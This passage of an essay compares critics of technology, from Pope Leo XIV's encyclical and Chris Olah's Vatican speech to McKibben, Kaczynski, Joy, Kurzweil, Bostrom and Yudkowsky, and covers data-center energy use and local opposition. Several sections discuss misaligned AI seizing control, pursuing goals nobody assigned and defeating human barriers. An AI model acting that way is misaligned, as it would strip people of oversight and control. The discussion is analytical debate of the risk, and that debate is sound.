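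They also differ widely on invention. Leo XIV tells AI developers that innovation can be a way to take part in God's act of creation (111). This view rules out a general charge of playing God, but it gives developers a heavy responsibility to take as much care over the values in their designs as an author does with a book.

To support his claim that people can restrain power, Leo lists the founding of the Red Cross, the abolition of slavery, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1951 Refugee Convention (123). He acknowledges that all of them met resistance and that moral progress often suffers setbacks. Abolition is the most useful example against Kaczynski, who attributed the success of the ozone agreement to the low economic importance of the chemicals it phased out. Slavery was extremely important to the economies that relied on it. A follower of Kaczynski could reply that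 industrial societies no longer needed slaves, so abolition went with the trend of history. Historians disagree about how much this explains abolition. But the reply does expose a gap in Leo's argument, because he doesn't explain how a country or company that slows down would keep up with rivals that don't.

### An AI developer at the Vatican

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. He leads the company's research on what happens inside AI models, and Fortune (2026) describes him as a self-declared atheist. Anthropic published his speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026).

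Olah said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. The laboratories have to make money and stay at the front of research, governments compete with one another, and the people involved are subject to pride and ambition. He asked for critics outside the industry to tell the laboratories when they were failing. He particularly wanted the Church's help with sharing the benefits of AI with poor countries, working out how people can flourish alongside it, and judging what AI models are.

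A Vatican official acknowledged that the invitation was unusual and said it showed how seriously Pope Leo wanted to engage with the world, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership*. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) said it was unclear why only Anthropic was invited. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* interpreted Olah's speech as an argument that the development of advanced AI cannot be left to the companies that build it.

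Olah's admission carries some weight because it goes against his company's interest in appearing trustworthy, although a company can also gain trust by admitting a fault that all its competitors share. In his speech, he reported that religious leaders who had spoken to Anthropic shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". Leo is more critical on this point in the encyclical, where he asks people to question whether the technology has to come in the form, and at the speed, that the companies have chosen.

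The two men also differed about the nature of AI. Olah agreed that developers grow AI models instead of designing them part by part. But he said that his team keeps finding unsettling things inside them, including evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he didn't know what this meant. A state in a machine can function like fear without involving any feeling, so these findings don't refute Leo's statement that AI feels neither joy nor pain. But they make the question harder to treat as settled, and if Leo is mistaken, people could be mistreating the machines.

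### Whether harm requires understanding

Even if AI only imitates understanding, as Leo claims, it can still be dangerous. A virus can kill millions of people without understanding anything. In Leo's own examples, someone wrongly refused a job or a loan by an algorithm suffers the same loss whether or not the algorithm understands the decision.

A misaligned takeover would require more of the machine, which would have to predict how people would react and find ways to defeat them. Many people would call that understanding. Leo XIV seems to mean that AI has no inner experience of what it does, since most of what he lists as missing is feeling, experience and conscience. A machine without any of these could still make an effective plan. If he means instead that AI will always be too poor an imitation to do such things, he is making a prediction that researchers can test and that, by his own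 warning, could soon be out of date.

In this second sense, Leo's claim gives people more reason to worry. A soldier's conscience may lead him to refuse a monstrous order. If Leo is right, a machine has no conscience and would refuse only if its developers had successfully trained it to.

The 2025 note's claim that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them (45) would do more to weaken the warning. If that were always true, no AI could seize control in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it, and human misuse would be the main danger. But the claim does not fit well with Leo's description of AI as something that people cultivate. Developers can choose how to train a system without deciding every goal it learns, just as a gardener chooses the seed and the soil without deciding where every branch will grow. Leo concludes only that people urgently need more scientific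 research and more moral reflection (98), but his comparison supports the fear of losing control better than the note's argument about weapons does.

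## Environmental objections, from natural limits to data centers

Francis described the technocratic paradigm in an encyclical about the environment, and many nonreligious environmentalists share his dislike of treating nature as raw material. They have two main arguments against advanced technology. One is that a world wholly managed by humans or machines has lost something valuable, even if everything in it is healthy. The other is that industrial growth uses up or poisons what living things need. Cheap, clean energy would largely answer the argument about growth, but it could also make it easier to manage the whole world.

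### Nature that nobody manages

In *The End of Nature* (1989), the American writer Bill McKibben argued that humanity had already ended nature as something independent of people. People had always altered particular places, but they could still find unaltered ones elsewhere. By changing the atmosphere, industry had changed temperature and rainfall everywhere, so even a remote forest now grew in weather that people had partly made. McKibben knew that trees and storms would continue, but he thought most of nature's meaning lay in the independence it had lost. He also feared that people would respond to the damage by managing the planet even more closely.

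In *Enough* (2003), McKibben applied the same thinking to human beings, writing about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. The Kirkus review lists his main fears: rich parents buying genes that turn their children into a superspecies, atom-sized machines that can make anything, and people who never die and so fill the planet. According to Gessert's review, McKibben expected biotechnology to deliver better health, greater intelligence and longer lives, but thought the harm from altering inherited genes would far outweigh these benefits.

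The Center for Genetics and Society notes that McKibben feared a genetic dictatorship less than improvements that people would want. If some parents add intelligence to their embryos, others will worry that their own children can't compete. Next year's additions will be better, so the pressure never ends. Kaczynski's example of the stress-relieving drug works the same way, except that an adult can stop taking a drug, while a child cannot remove the genes her parents chose and will pass them on. McKibben therefore called these technologies "anti-choice", a phrase quoted in Bailey's hostile review, *Enough already*.

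An obvious reply to McKibben is that nobody chooses their own genes now. Some children inherit cystic fibrosis by chance, which hardly seems to respect their liberty. His best answer is that genes inherited by chance aren't part of anyone's plan for the child. A girl whose parents paid for musical talent may wonder whether she loves the piano or is carrying out their design. McKibben values the unplanned part of a person for much the same reason that he values an unplanned forest.

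The philosopher Robert Elliot had defended this way of valuing nature in *Faking Nature* (1982). He imagined a mining company that digs up a stretch of coast and then restores every dune and plant exactly. Elliot thought the restored coast would be worth less than the untouched one, as a perfect forgery is worth less than the original painting, because part of a thing's value comes from how it came to exist.

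The historian William Cronon pointed out in *The Trouble with Wilderness* (1995) that much of the land Americans admired as untouched had been home to Native people, who had hunted on it and burned it for centuries before the government removed them. If any human influence ends nature, then nature ended long before anyone burned coal. McKibben's argument is stronger if nature's independence from people is a matter of degree. A forest where people burn the undergrowth every few years is still full of events that nobody planned, while a forest where machines control which seeds sprout has hardly any. On this version of the argument, the title of his 1989 book, *The End of Nature*, was premature, but nature still has a great deal of independence that could be lost.

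People who care about individual animals may also disagree with him. Most wild animals die young, many from hunger or parasites, and someone who cares greatly about their suffering could welcome a manager who reduced it.

Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer who lives in Ireland, began as an environmental campaigner and now also criticizes technology on Christian grounds. He broke with mainstream environmentalism partly because it had come to treat carbon as the whole problem and was willing to cover wild hills with wind turbines. He joined the Orthodox Church in 2021. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" for the combination of money, state power and technology that, in his view, uproots people from their land, traditions and worship. He argues that it turns living places into resources, and that people are trying to replace God and escape the limits of being creatures. He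 also takes seriously the possibility that a malign spiritual power is entering the world through AI.

These reasons usually support each other, but one can apply without the other. If machines restored the forests and left them alone, Kingsnorth's ecological complaint would lose much of its force, but his religious complaint would remain. A reader who doesn't believe in malign spirits cannot test Kingsnorth's suspicions about AI. But people who don't share his faith can still follow his advice to decide which technologies they will refuse and then live within those limits.

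### The bet on collapse

The argument about growth starts from arithmetic. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and is 19 times as large after a century. Efficiency can reduce the materials and energy behind each unit of output, but it can't reduce them to nothing, so growth in material use has to stop eventually. The arithmetic doesn't show when that growth will stop, or whether it will end in a crash or level off gradually.

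Kirkpatrick Sale, an American writer, expected a crash within decades. In 1995 he published *Rebels Against the Future*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites, and Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, interviewed him. Elon University has preserved some of Sale's answers in a database of early predictions about the internet. He objected that computers helped powerful organizations make money and goods more efficiently, destroying nature faster than ever in the process.

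Kelly pressed Sale for a date. In CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), Sale recalls that he had never thought about one and "blurted out" 2020, partly because it reminded him of an eye test. Kelly then produced a check for $1,000 and bet that in 2020 the world would not even be close to the convergence of three disasters that Sale had described. They left the decision to William Patrick, an editor who had worked with both. Kelly published Patrick's ruling of 31 December 2020 in full in *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (2021).

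| Criterion | What Sale predicted | How Patrick scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic collapse | The dollar, yen and mark become worthless, in a slump many times worse than that of the 1930s | Kelly won easily, since the major currencies were sound and American share prices had reached a record |
| War between rich and poor | The poorest fifth rebel within rich societies, and poor nations rise up against rich ones | A toss-up with an edge to Sale, because of terrorism, riots and armed political unrest |
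| Environmental disaster | Places such as Australia and much of Africa become unlivable | Sale won, because fires, floods, storms and melting ice had brought the world at least close to disaster |

The wager required all three disasters to converge, so Patrick gave the victory to Kelly, though he called it "a squeaker". He was generous to Sale on the environment, given that Sale had expected the ozone hole to make Australia unlivable and more than 20 million people still lived there. Kelly thought the Covid-19 pandemic was the best evidence on Sale's side, if a virus counts as an environmental backlash against crowded cities. But he thought Sale, who was right about many of the problems, had underestimated people's ability to deal with them, and that the pandemic showed this too, because scientists had produced vaccines in less than a year.

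Sale had conceded in 2019 that the collapse "hasn't come yet", but pointed to record heat, 65 countries at war and $247 trillion of debt. After the ruling he turned down Kelly's offer of another 25 years at double or nothing. The political scientist David Karpf (2023) writes that Sale took a year to admit defeat, then agreed to send a check to the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that Kelly supports. Karpf would have preferred to ask whether the world had moved closer to Sale's pessimism or Kelly's optimism since 1995. Patrick's reading fits the words of the bet better. Karpf's question has no simple answer either, because extreme poverty had fallen sharply while the climate had grown hotter.

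The bet is almost no evidence of how confident Sale was, because he reasoned that if he was right, nobody would be collecting bets in 2020, and if he was wrong, a thousand dollars would be worth much less by then. A single bet is also little evidence about natural limits. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, and he lost. But Karpf reports that when economists later simulated the same bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, Ehrlich's side won 63% of the time.

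The blog Ecosophia argues that Sale had a strong case against endless material expansion but was wrong to conclude that a crash was near. That seems fair. His predicted date for collapse passed without one, which is strong evidence against treating imminent collapse as certain but very little evidence against the claim that growth has physical limits.

### How much electricity and water data centers use

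Opponents of AI now make the material argument mostly about data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the expected world total and slightly more than Japan uses today. These figures cover all data centers, including those that store photographs and process payments, but the agency named AI as the main reason for the growth.

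The agency put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. It estimated water consumption, including the water that power stations use to supply the electricity, at about 560 billion litres a year, rising to some 1,200 billion by 2030. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2024) estimated that data centers used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. It found that they directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023.

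A world average is a poor measure of the burden on places where data centers cluster. In Ireland they used 22% of all metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Their water use is also a much bigger problem in a desert than beside a large river. Operators can often save electricity by cooling with evaporation, which consumes water, or save water by cooling with air, which usually takes more electricity.

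### The campaigns against data centers

Local opposition grew quickly in 2025. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June of that year. Much of this sum represents delays, so it overstates what campaigners have stopped for good. But some of their victories were clear:

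- In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center called Project Blue after residents objected to its demands for water and power.
- In the same month, St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers.
- In December 2025, the council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously turned down another project, although a former senator had lobbied for it.

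In December 2025, more than 230 environmental organizations, including Food & Water Watch and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress to halt construction of new data centers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium that would last until the country had strong AI safeguards. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centers in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

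Apart from a few attacks, opponents of data centers have used public hearings, lawsuits, petitions and elections. They include conservatives and progressives, and many do not object to AI itself. They worry about their electricity bills, wells, farmland and sleep. In Memphis, Tennessee, the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, threatened to sue the AI company xAI in 2025 over air pollution from the gas turbines that powered its data center.

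Companies can answer many of these objections and still build data centers. After the vote in Tucson, the developer of Project Blue pursued the site outside city limits and switched to a design that would use little water for cooling. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator required new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand, and to meet 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable power from within the country. The rule makes it possible to build data centers again around Dublin, where the grid operator had in effect stopped connecting them.

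### Are environmentalists Kaczynski's heirs?

Opponents of data centers are sometimes compared with Kaczynski, as environmentalists were in the 1990s. Fleming describes how conservative commentators, stung by attempts to blame the right for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, blamed environmentalists for the Unabomber a few months later. One of them compared the manifesto to a book by Al Gore, then the vice president.

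Fleming looked for the influence of environmentalist writers in the same archives he searched for Kaczynski's motives. He also compared the structure of Kaczynski's ideas with that of three environmental ideologies that writers have attributed to Kaczynski.

Radical environmentalists, such as Earth First! members, tend to see nature as a community of lives that depend on one another, and many consider life sacred. Kaczynski instead saw a violent struggle for survival in which killing was natural. Green anarchists share his hatred of large organizations, but he mocked equality, which is central to their thinking. He called himself an anarchist because he wanted a recognized label, and later described the choice as "a big, big mistake". Right-wing ecologists want to protect a race or nation and usually to reduce the population. Kaczynski rejected racial superiority, regarded overpopulation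 as a symptom of technology, and told revolutionaries to have as many children as they could.

Fleming did find that Kaczynski owed one real debt, his idea of wildness, to the environmental historian Roderick Nash. Kaczynski also read radical environmentalist journals and apparently chose some of his targets from one of them. But he treated the movement mainly as a source of recruits. He wrote to Friends of the Earth in the 1970s hoping to meet people who shared his views on technology, and tried to persuade Earth First! that wilderness was a side issue. By 2016 he was telling his followers to keep their movement separate from radical environmentalism. Fleming concludes that Kaczynski's motives were anti-technological rather than ecological.

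Fleming cites a study by Michael Loadenthal of 11,562 illegal incidents linked to the environmental and animal-rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Four were fatal, and Kaczynski carried out three of them. The other was the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal-rights activist, who said he had acted to protect Muslims. Without Kaczynski, the study contains no clear case of an environmentalist killing for the environment. Since 2010, however, self-described ecofascists have murdered people in Christchurch, El Paso and Buffalo, and Fleming considers it likely that some environmentalists will turn to lethal violence in future.

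Fleming also suggests a useful test, asking what would change a critic's mind. Many environmentalists would welcome a technology that stopped climate change and protected the remaining wilderness. Karpf recalls that campaigners in the 1990s were excited about solar panels, windmills and hybrid cars. No such invention would have satisfied Kaczynski, because he considered rational management of the environment incompatible with freedom.

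McKibben and Kingsnorth are harder to classify, since they too would regret a perfectly managed planet. Kingsnorth even wrote in his essay *Dark Ecology* (2013) that he found Kaczynski's arguments convincing and worried that reading them might change his life. Yet he ended by recommending that people withdraw from the struggle, protect wild land, work with their hands and build refuges for what they value. People who share a premise about technology can disagree completely about whether it permits killing, so the premise alone is poor evidence that someone is dangerous.

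### What these objections say about runaway AI

If a company ran its data center on new solar and geothermal power, recycled its water and paid for its own connection to the grid, the neighbours would have few environmental complaints left. The AI inside could still be a superintelligence with goals that nobody intended. A dangerous system might also need very little electricity if researchers found more efficient methods. Blocking data centers can slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but only if the companies can't build elsewhere.

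The argument about growth does apply to one kind of runaway AI, a self-improving machine economy whose energy use keeps growing. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, roughly a six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. At 2.3% growth a year, this would reach 1% of that sunlight in about 180 years, enough to warm the surface by about 0.7°C on top of the greenhouse effect. A machine economy that doubled its energy use every year would get there in about six years. Nuclear fusion would not prevent this. Solar panels would add much less heat because they use sunlight that already reaches the Earth, but they would need enormous areas of land or sea. Clean power is therefore a much better answer to complaints about today's data centers than to concerns about unlimited growth.

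AI may also help protect the environment. The International Energy Agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, several times what it expected data centers to emit. It warned that nothing yet ensured such wide use, and that people could cancel some of the gains, for example by taking self-driving cars instead of trains. Tests of particular applications are firmer evidence. In 2023, Google and American Airlines reported that pilots on 70 test flights reduced heat-trapping vapour trails by 54% by using AI predictions to avoid the air where they form. Fernando Paolo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* that they had used machine learning to map vessels in satellite images of the oceans, and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Governments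 can use such maps to catch illegal fishing.

These benefits are a good reply to someone who objects only to AI's footprint. The map of fishing vessels is only partly welcome to someone who values unmanaged nature, because it protects the sea by monitoring more of it. A superintelligence that did exactly what people asked could go much further. It could steer storms away from coasts, adjust the population of every species and keep each forest in perfect health. People would still control it, but hardly anything on Earth would happen without its approval. McKibben's argument applies fully to this success, though it gives no reason to expect that an AI would escape control.

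People could ask the same machine to leave large areas alone. Kaczynski would have objected that such places were wild only because the machine allowed it. But national parks already exist only because people allow them, and a wolf in one still hunts without anyone deciding what it will catch. If McKibben mainly values events that nobody planned, a reserve could keep most of them, as long as the machine did not intervene when a drought came or a species began to die out.

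## Technologists who share the fear but keep the technology

Unlike McKibben and Kingsnorth, who criticized the technology industry from outside, Bill Joy had helped to build it. He wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and worked on the Java programming language. In 1998 he began to fear where his field was heading, partly because of a passage by Kaczynski he found in a book by Kurzweil.

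### How the manifesto reached computer scientists

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes a coming merger of people and machines. Kurzweil quotes the manifesto's scenarios, in which machines make all the decisions or serve a tiny elite, and names Kaczynski as their author only on the next page. He adds that Kaczynski's tactics deserve condemnation and punishment. Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint in a hotel bar after a conference where both had spoken.

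In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that this passage troubled him more than anything else in the preprint. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane". One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. But he didn't think calling Kaczynski a Luddite answered the argument, and he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He began handing the book to friends and watching their faces when they found out who had written the passage.

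Joy made less use of the passage than this story suggests, and his main argument doesn't depend on Kaczynski. Kaczynski had described people drifting into dependence on machines. Joy treated this as another case of unintended consequences, like bacteria becoming resistant because doctors overused antibiotics. He then moved on to accidents and malicious use, which the passage doesn't discuss.

He found further support in *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec writes that when North and South America joined, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argues, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. He thinks governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Kaczynski later used a similar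 argument against Kurzweil's hope of immortality.

### Self-replication, small groups and relinquishment

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a single thing that doubled every hour would number more than a billion after 30 hours if nothing stopped it. Joy had seen copying get out of control in computer networks, but the worst result there was a disabled network.

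He also expected these technologies to put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials, secret information and large facilities, but Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge. An invented example illustrates why he feared the spread of this ability even if nearly everybody who had it was careful. If each group able to cause a catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the yearly risk would be one in 100,000 with ten independent groups and 63% with a million.

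Joy didn't expect scientists to stop by themselves. The physicists who built the atomic bomb began because they feared Hitler would get one, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy blamed momentum, and he expected profit to create even more. He also compared the risks. Before the first test, the physicists had calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, which is at least 100,000 times as high. The comparison is rough because Leslie's figure is a personal judgement about several centuries, while the physicists' figure is a calculation about one explosion.

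Joy rejected two other ways out. Colonizing space would leave most people behind, and the same problems might follow those who left. A defensive shield of tiny machines, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed, might malfunction and attack the living world. Joy instead proposed *relinquishment*, giving up research into technologies judged too dangerous. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it. He wanted inspectors to check companies as well as government laboratories. He also wanted scientists to take an oath like the one doctors take and to report colleagues who broke it.

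Joy's premise makes this remedy harder to apply. If knowledge alone is enough to cause a disaster, inspectors have to watch everyone who has it, whereas they can look for the factory when a technology needs a large one. Joy admitted that verification would have to be on an unprecedented scale and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

In 2000, he thought a breakthrough to assemblers, machines that could build things molecule by molecule and copy themselves, was quite likely within 20 years. It had not happened by 2020. He also expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which means doubling their power every 18 months, and he thought this might make an intelligent robot possible.

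### The people missing from Joy's future

Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers connected with Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused Joy of tunnel vision because he followed the technology and ignored everything around it. In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a small nuclear generator in every home. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours of power stations and treaties against the spread of weapons then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable only a year before Joy's essay, but consumers had since boycotted them and the seed company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

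These examples are good evidence against the claim that nobody controls technology. They also support Joy's argument, because they show that people can hold back a technology even when powerful companies want it. He was asking for the same kind of resistance, but deliberate and before an accident.

Brown and Duguid partly recognized this. They described Joy's essay as a possible "self-unfulfilling" prophecy, a warning that fails as a forecast because people act on it. They gave Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation as an example, though it is hard to show that his warning did much to prevent starvation. A better example is the chemist William Crookes's 1898 warning that wheat would run short unless chemists learned to make fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. German chemists were doing so on an industrial scale by 1913. If a warning can help prevent the disaster it predicts, the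 absence of that disaster doesn't prove the warning was foolish.

The two men forecast AI less accurately. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's command of language or ability to learn. They argued that people get their common sense from social life, which robots lacked, so robots would remain more of a metaphor than a threat. Language models have since acquired a wide command of language by training on what people wrote, without living among them. Their doubts about nanotechnology have held up much better. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), the two men agreed with Joy that self-replication posed a profound challenge to society.

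### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil accepted more of Joy's warning than they did. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) said that he had helped to alert Joy to these dangers and often defended him against sceptics, but he rejected Joy's remedy. He argued that cancer patients needed biotechnology and that banning a broad field would leave it to terrorists and others who ignored the law.

In this reply he quoted Kaczynski again, once more naming him only afterwards. In the quoted passage Kaczynski argues, like Ellul, that people can't keep only the good parts of technology. His example is medicine, which depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich industrial economy. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers were deeply entangled, but thought that the benefits were greater. This shared premise weakens Joy's position, because if the good and bad parts can't be separated, people can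 only accept nearly all of technology or give up nearly all of it.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that broad relinquishment would require a worldwide totalitarian state. He saw nanotechnology as the eventual result of many industries making their parts smaller, through hundreds of small steps that each look harmless. A government couldn't find one project to close, so it would have to suppress progress in general. He thought even this would probably fail, because research would continue underground while the responsible scientists who obeyed the ban would lack the tools to build defences.

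Kurzweil favoured what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Any machine that needed to copy itself would get its instructions from a secure central server, which could refuse to send them. He made exceptions, including one for a future defensive system. But if he could draw such lines, that weakens the premise he shared with Kaczynski, that technology's benefits can't be separated from its dangers. Hospitals, for example, don't need machines that can copy themselves in the wild. How closely a danger is tied to a benefit varies from one technology to another.

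Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, because he said they did less than a thousandth as much harm as networks did good. He expected people to try much harder against something deadly. However, defenders of computers usually study a new virus after it attacks, write a patch and restore the damaged machines from copies, and nobody can restore a dead population that way. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil accepted that tiny machines might destroy the living world in about 90 minutes once they had spread through it, so the defence would have to be ready beforehand.

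This brought Kurzweil back to the shield that Joy considered too dangerous. He replied that the human immune system also sometimes attacks the body, yet people would die within weeks without one. That is a good reply if hostile machines are certain to arrive. But while germs already exist, nobody has yet built the machines that this shield would fight, and Joy wanted them never to be built.

Kurzweil conceded that none of these defences would work against a superintelligence, because it would find its way around barriers designed by a lesser intelligence. He hoped that AI would absorb human values if people fostered good ones and developed AI gradually in an open market. "If this sounds vague, it is," he wrote. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the book treated the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but not those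 of AI.

### Another starting point

Max More, who founded a transhumanist group called the Extropians, wrote an impatient reply to Joy titled *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had thought about these dangers for years. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians' email discussions. They wanted much of what Kurzweil wanted, including longer lives and greater intelligence, and they came to worry about AI because it might destroy that future.

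In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom doubted that governments could completely prevent the development of any technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with machines that copy themselves, a single breach could be fatal. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. If terrorists could make a new virus in 10 years and doctors a vaccine in 15, people would be exposed for five years. Without permanently stopping either technology, governments could delay the virus by three years and bring the vaccine forward by three, so that the vaccine arrived a year before the virus.

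The proposal avoids Kurzweil's choice between accepting a field and suppressing it, but it requires knowing which research is protective. Work on how viruses spread helps both doctors and attackers. Research that makes an AI follow instructions may make it safer, but it may also make it more profitable and so lead companies to build stronger systems sooner.

Bostrom originally used this idea to argue for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, not for stopping AI. In a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, he wrote that a friendly superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

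Yudkowsky's early views were even further from Joy's. He has said that reading a book by Vinge as a teenager persuaded him to devote his life to bringing about the Singularity. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He later decided that this was a mistake, because a machine can understand what people value without having any reason to pursue it. From then on he wanted researchers to solve alignment before building a superintelligence.

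In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. He considered a strategy unworkable if a few defectors could ruin it, and he put relinquishing AI in this group. He thought strategies that needed a majority were difficult but sometimes possible. He preferred those that a small, talented group could carry out alone, such as building a friendly superintelligence before anyone built a hostile one.

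### From building superintelligence to halting it

By 2025 Yudkowsky was asking for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because developers can't reliably give it the goals they intend. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded under another name to bring about superintelligence.

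Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty against developing more powerful AI. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient methods should be illegal. If a country built a large unmonitored data center and diplomacy failed, they would want other governments to destroy it.

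This plan is close to what Joy proposed, but for one technology. It is also less vulnerable than Joy's proposal to Kurzweil's argument about tyranny. Developers of the most powerful AI systems use very large numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that consume as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can look for those chips and buildings without watching every scientist. This advantage would shrink if researchers learned to train powerful systems on ordinary computers, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well. Restricting research is much closer to policing knowledge, and Yudkowsky's own 2008 objection still applies to it.

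People who expect great things from technology can have a strong reason to delay it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom supposed that civilization could last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of ten million years to raise the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point. The calculation depends on counting people who don't yet exist, and many readers will refuse to give them so much weight.

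A similar calculation works for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save more people now living than it would lose if researchers used the year to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

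Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree more about what a year of delay would achieve than about the value of technology. Kurzweil takes the danger seriously, and Joy quotes him as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". But he thinks broad bans increase the danger by weakening the people who build defences. Yudkowsky and Soares think no defence can be built against a hostile superintelligence, so they count each year without a superintelligence as a gain.

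They reject almost all of Kaczynski's other views. They want to keep hospitals, power stations and most computers, and they want governments, which he considered part of the problem, to enforce the halt. They also hope researchers will find ways to make people more intelligent, perhaps intelligent enough to solve alignment. Kaczynski would have considered such enhancement one of the worst things the system could do to human beings.

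The losses would differ just as much. Roughly half the people alive today eat food grown with synthetic fertilizer, which Crookes had asked chemists to invent. If the industrial system collapsed, as Kaczynski wanted, a large share of humanity would starve. A halt to more powerful AI would deprive people of the cures and wealth such AI might have brought, which could be a great deal, but they would keep everything they have now.

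### Who took what from whom

After Kaczynski's death, the newsletter Pessimists Archive described his AI scenarios and said they would sound "very familiar" to anyone following current concerns. It warned that the "AI doomerism Kaczynski amplifies" could lead to excessive regulation and leave powerful AI in the hands of a few. The ideas are similar, but that doesn't show that one writer learned from another.

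| Writer | Earlier writer | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Kaczynski | Quotes the manifesto in 1999, 2000 and 2005 |
| Joy | Kaczynski, through Kurzweil | Prints the AI passage and says that it troubled him |
| Kelly | Kaczynski | Discusses him in a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010) |
| Kaczynski | Kurzweil and Kelly | Quotes both in order to attack them |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Good and Vinge | Cite both on machines that surpass people |
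| Yudkowsky and Soares | Kaczynski | Resemblance only, in wanting to stop a technology that they think people can't control |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky probably came across the manifesto passage, since Kurzweil's book and Joy's essay were widely read in their circle. But they didn't need it, because Good had described the intelligence explosion 30 years before the manifesto appeared. The passage is also much closer to recent warnings about gradual disempowerment than to the takeover that worries Yudkowsky most. The resemblance is close enough that it would be worth checking the sources for those warnings.

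Kaczynski's publisher has made the connection with Joy look stronger than it was. The opening pages of *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings, present Joy and Kurzweil as technology enthusiasts who had expressed "regard" for his work. The quotation from Joy omits his statement that Kaczynski's actions were murderous and criminally insane. It also replaces "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]", so Joy appears to find merit in all of it.

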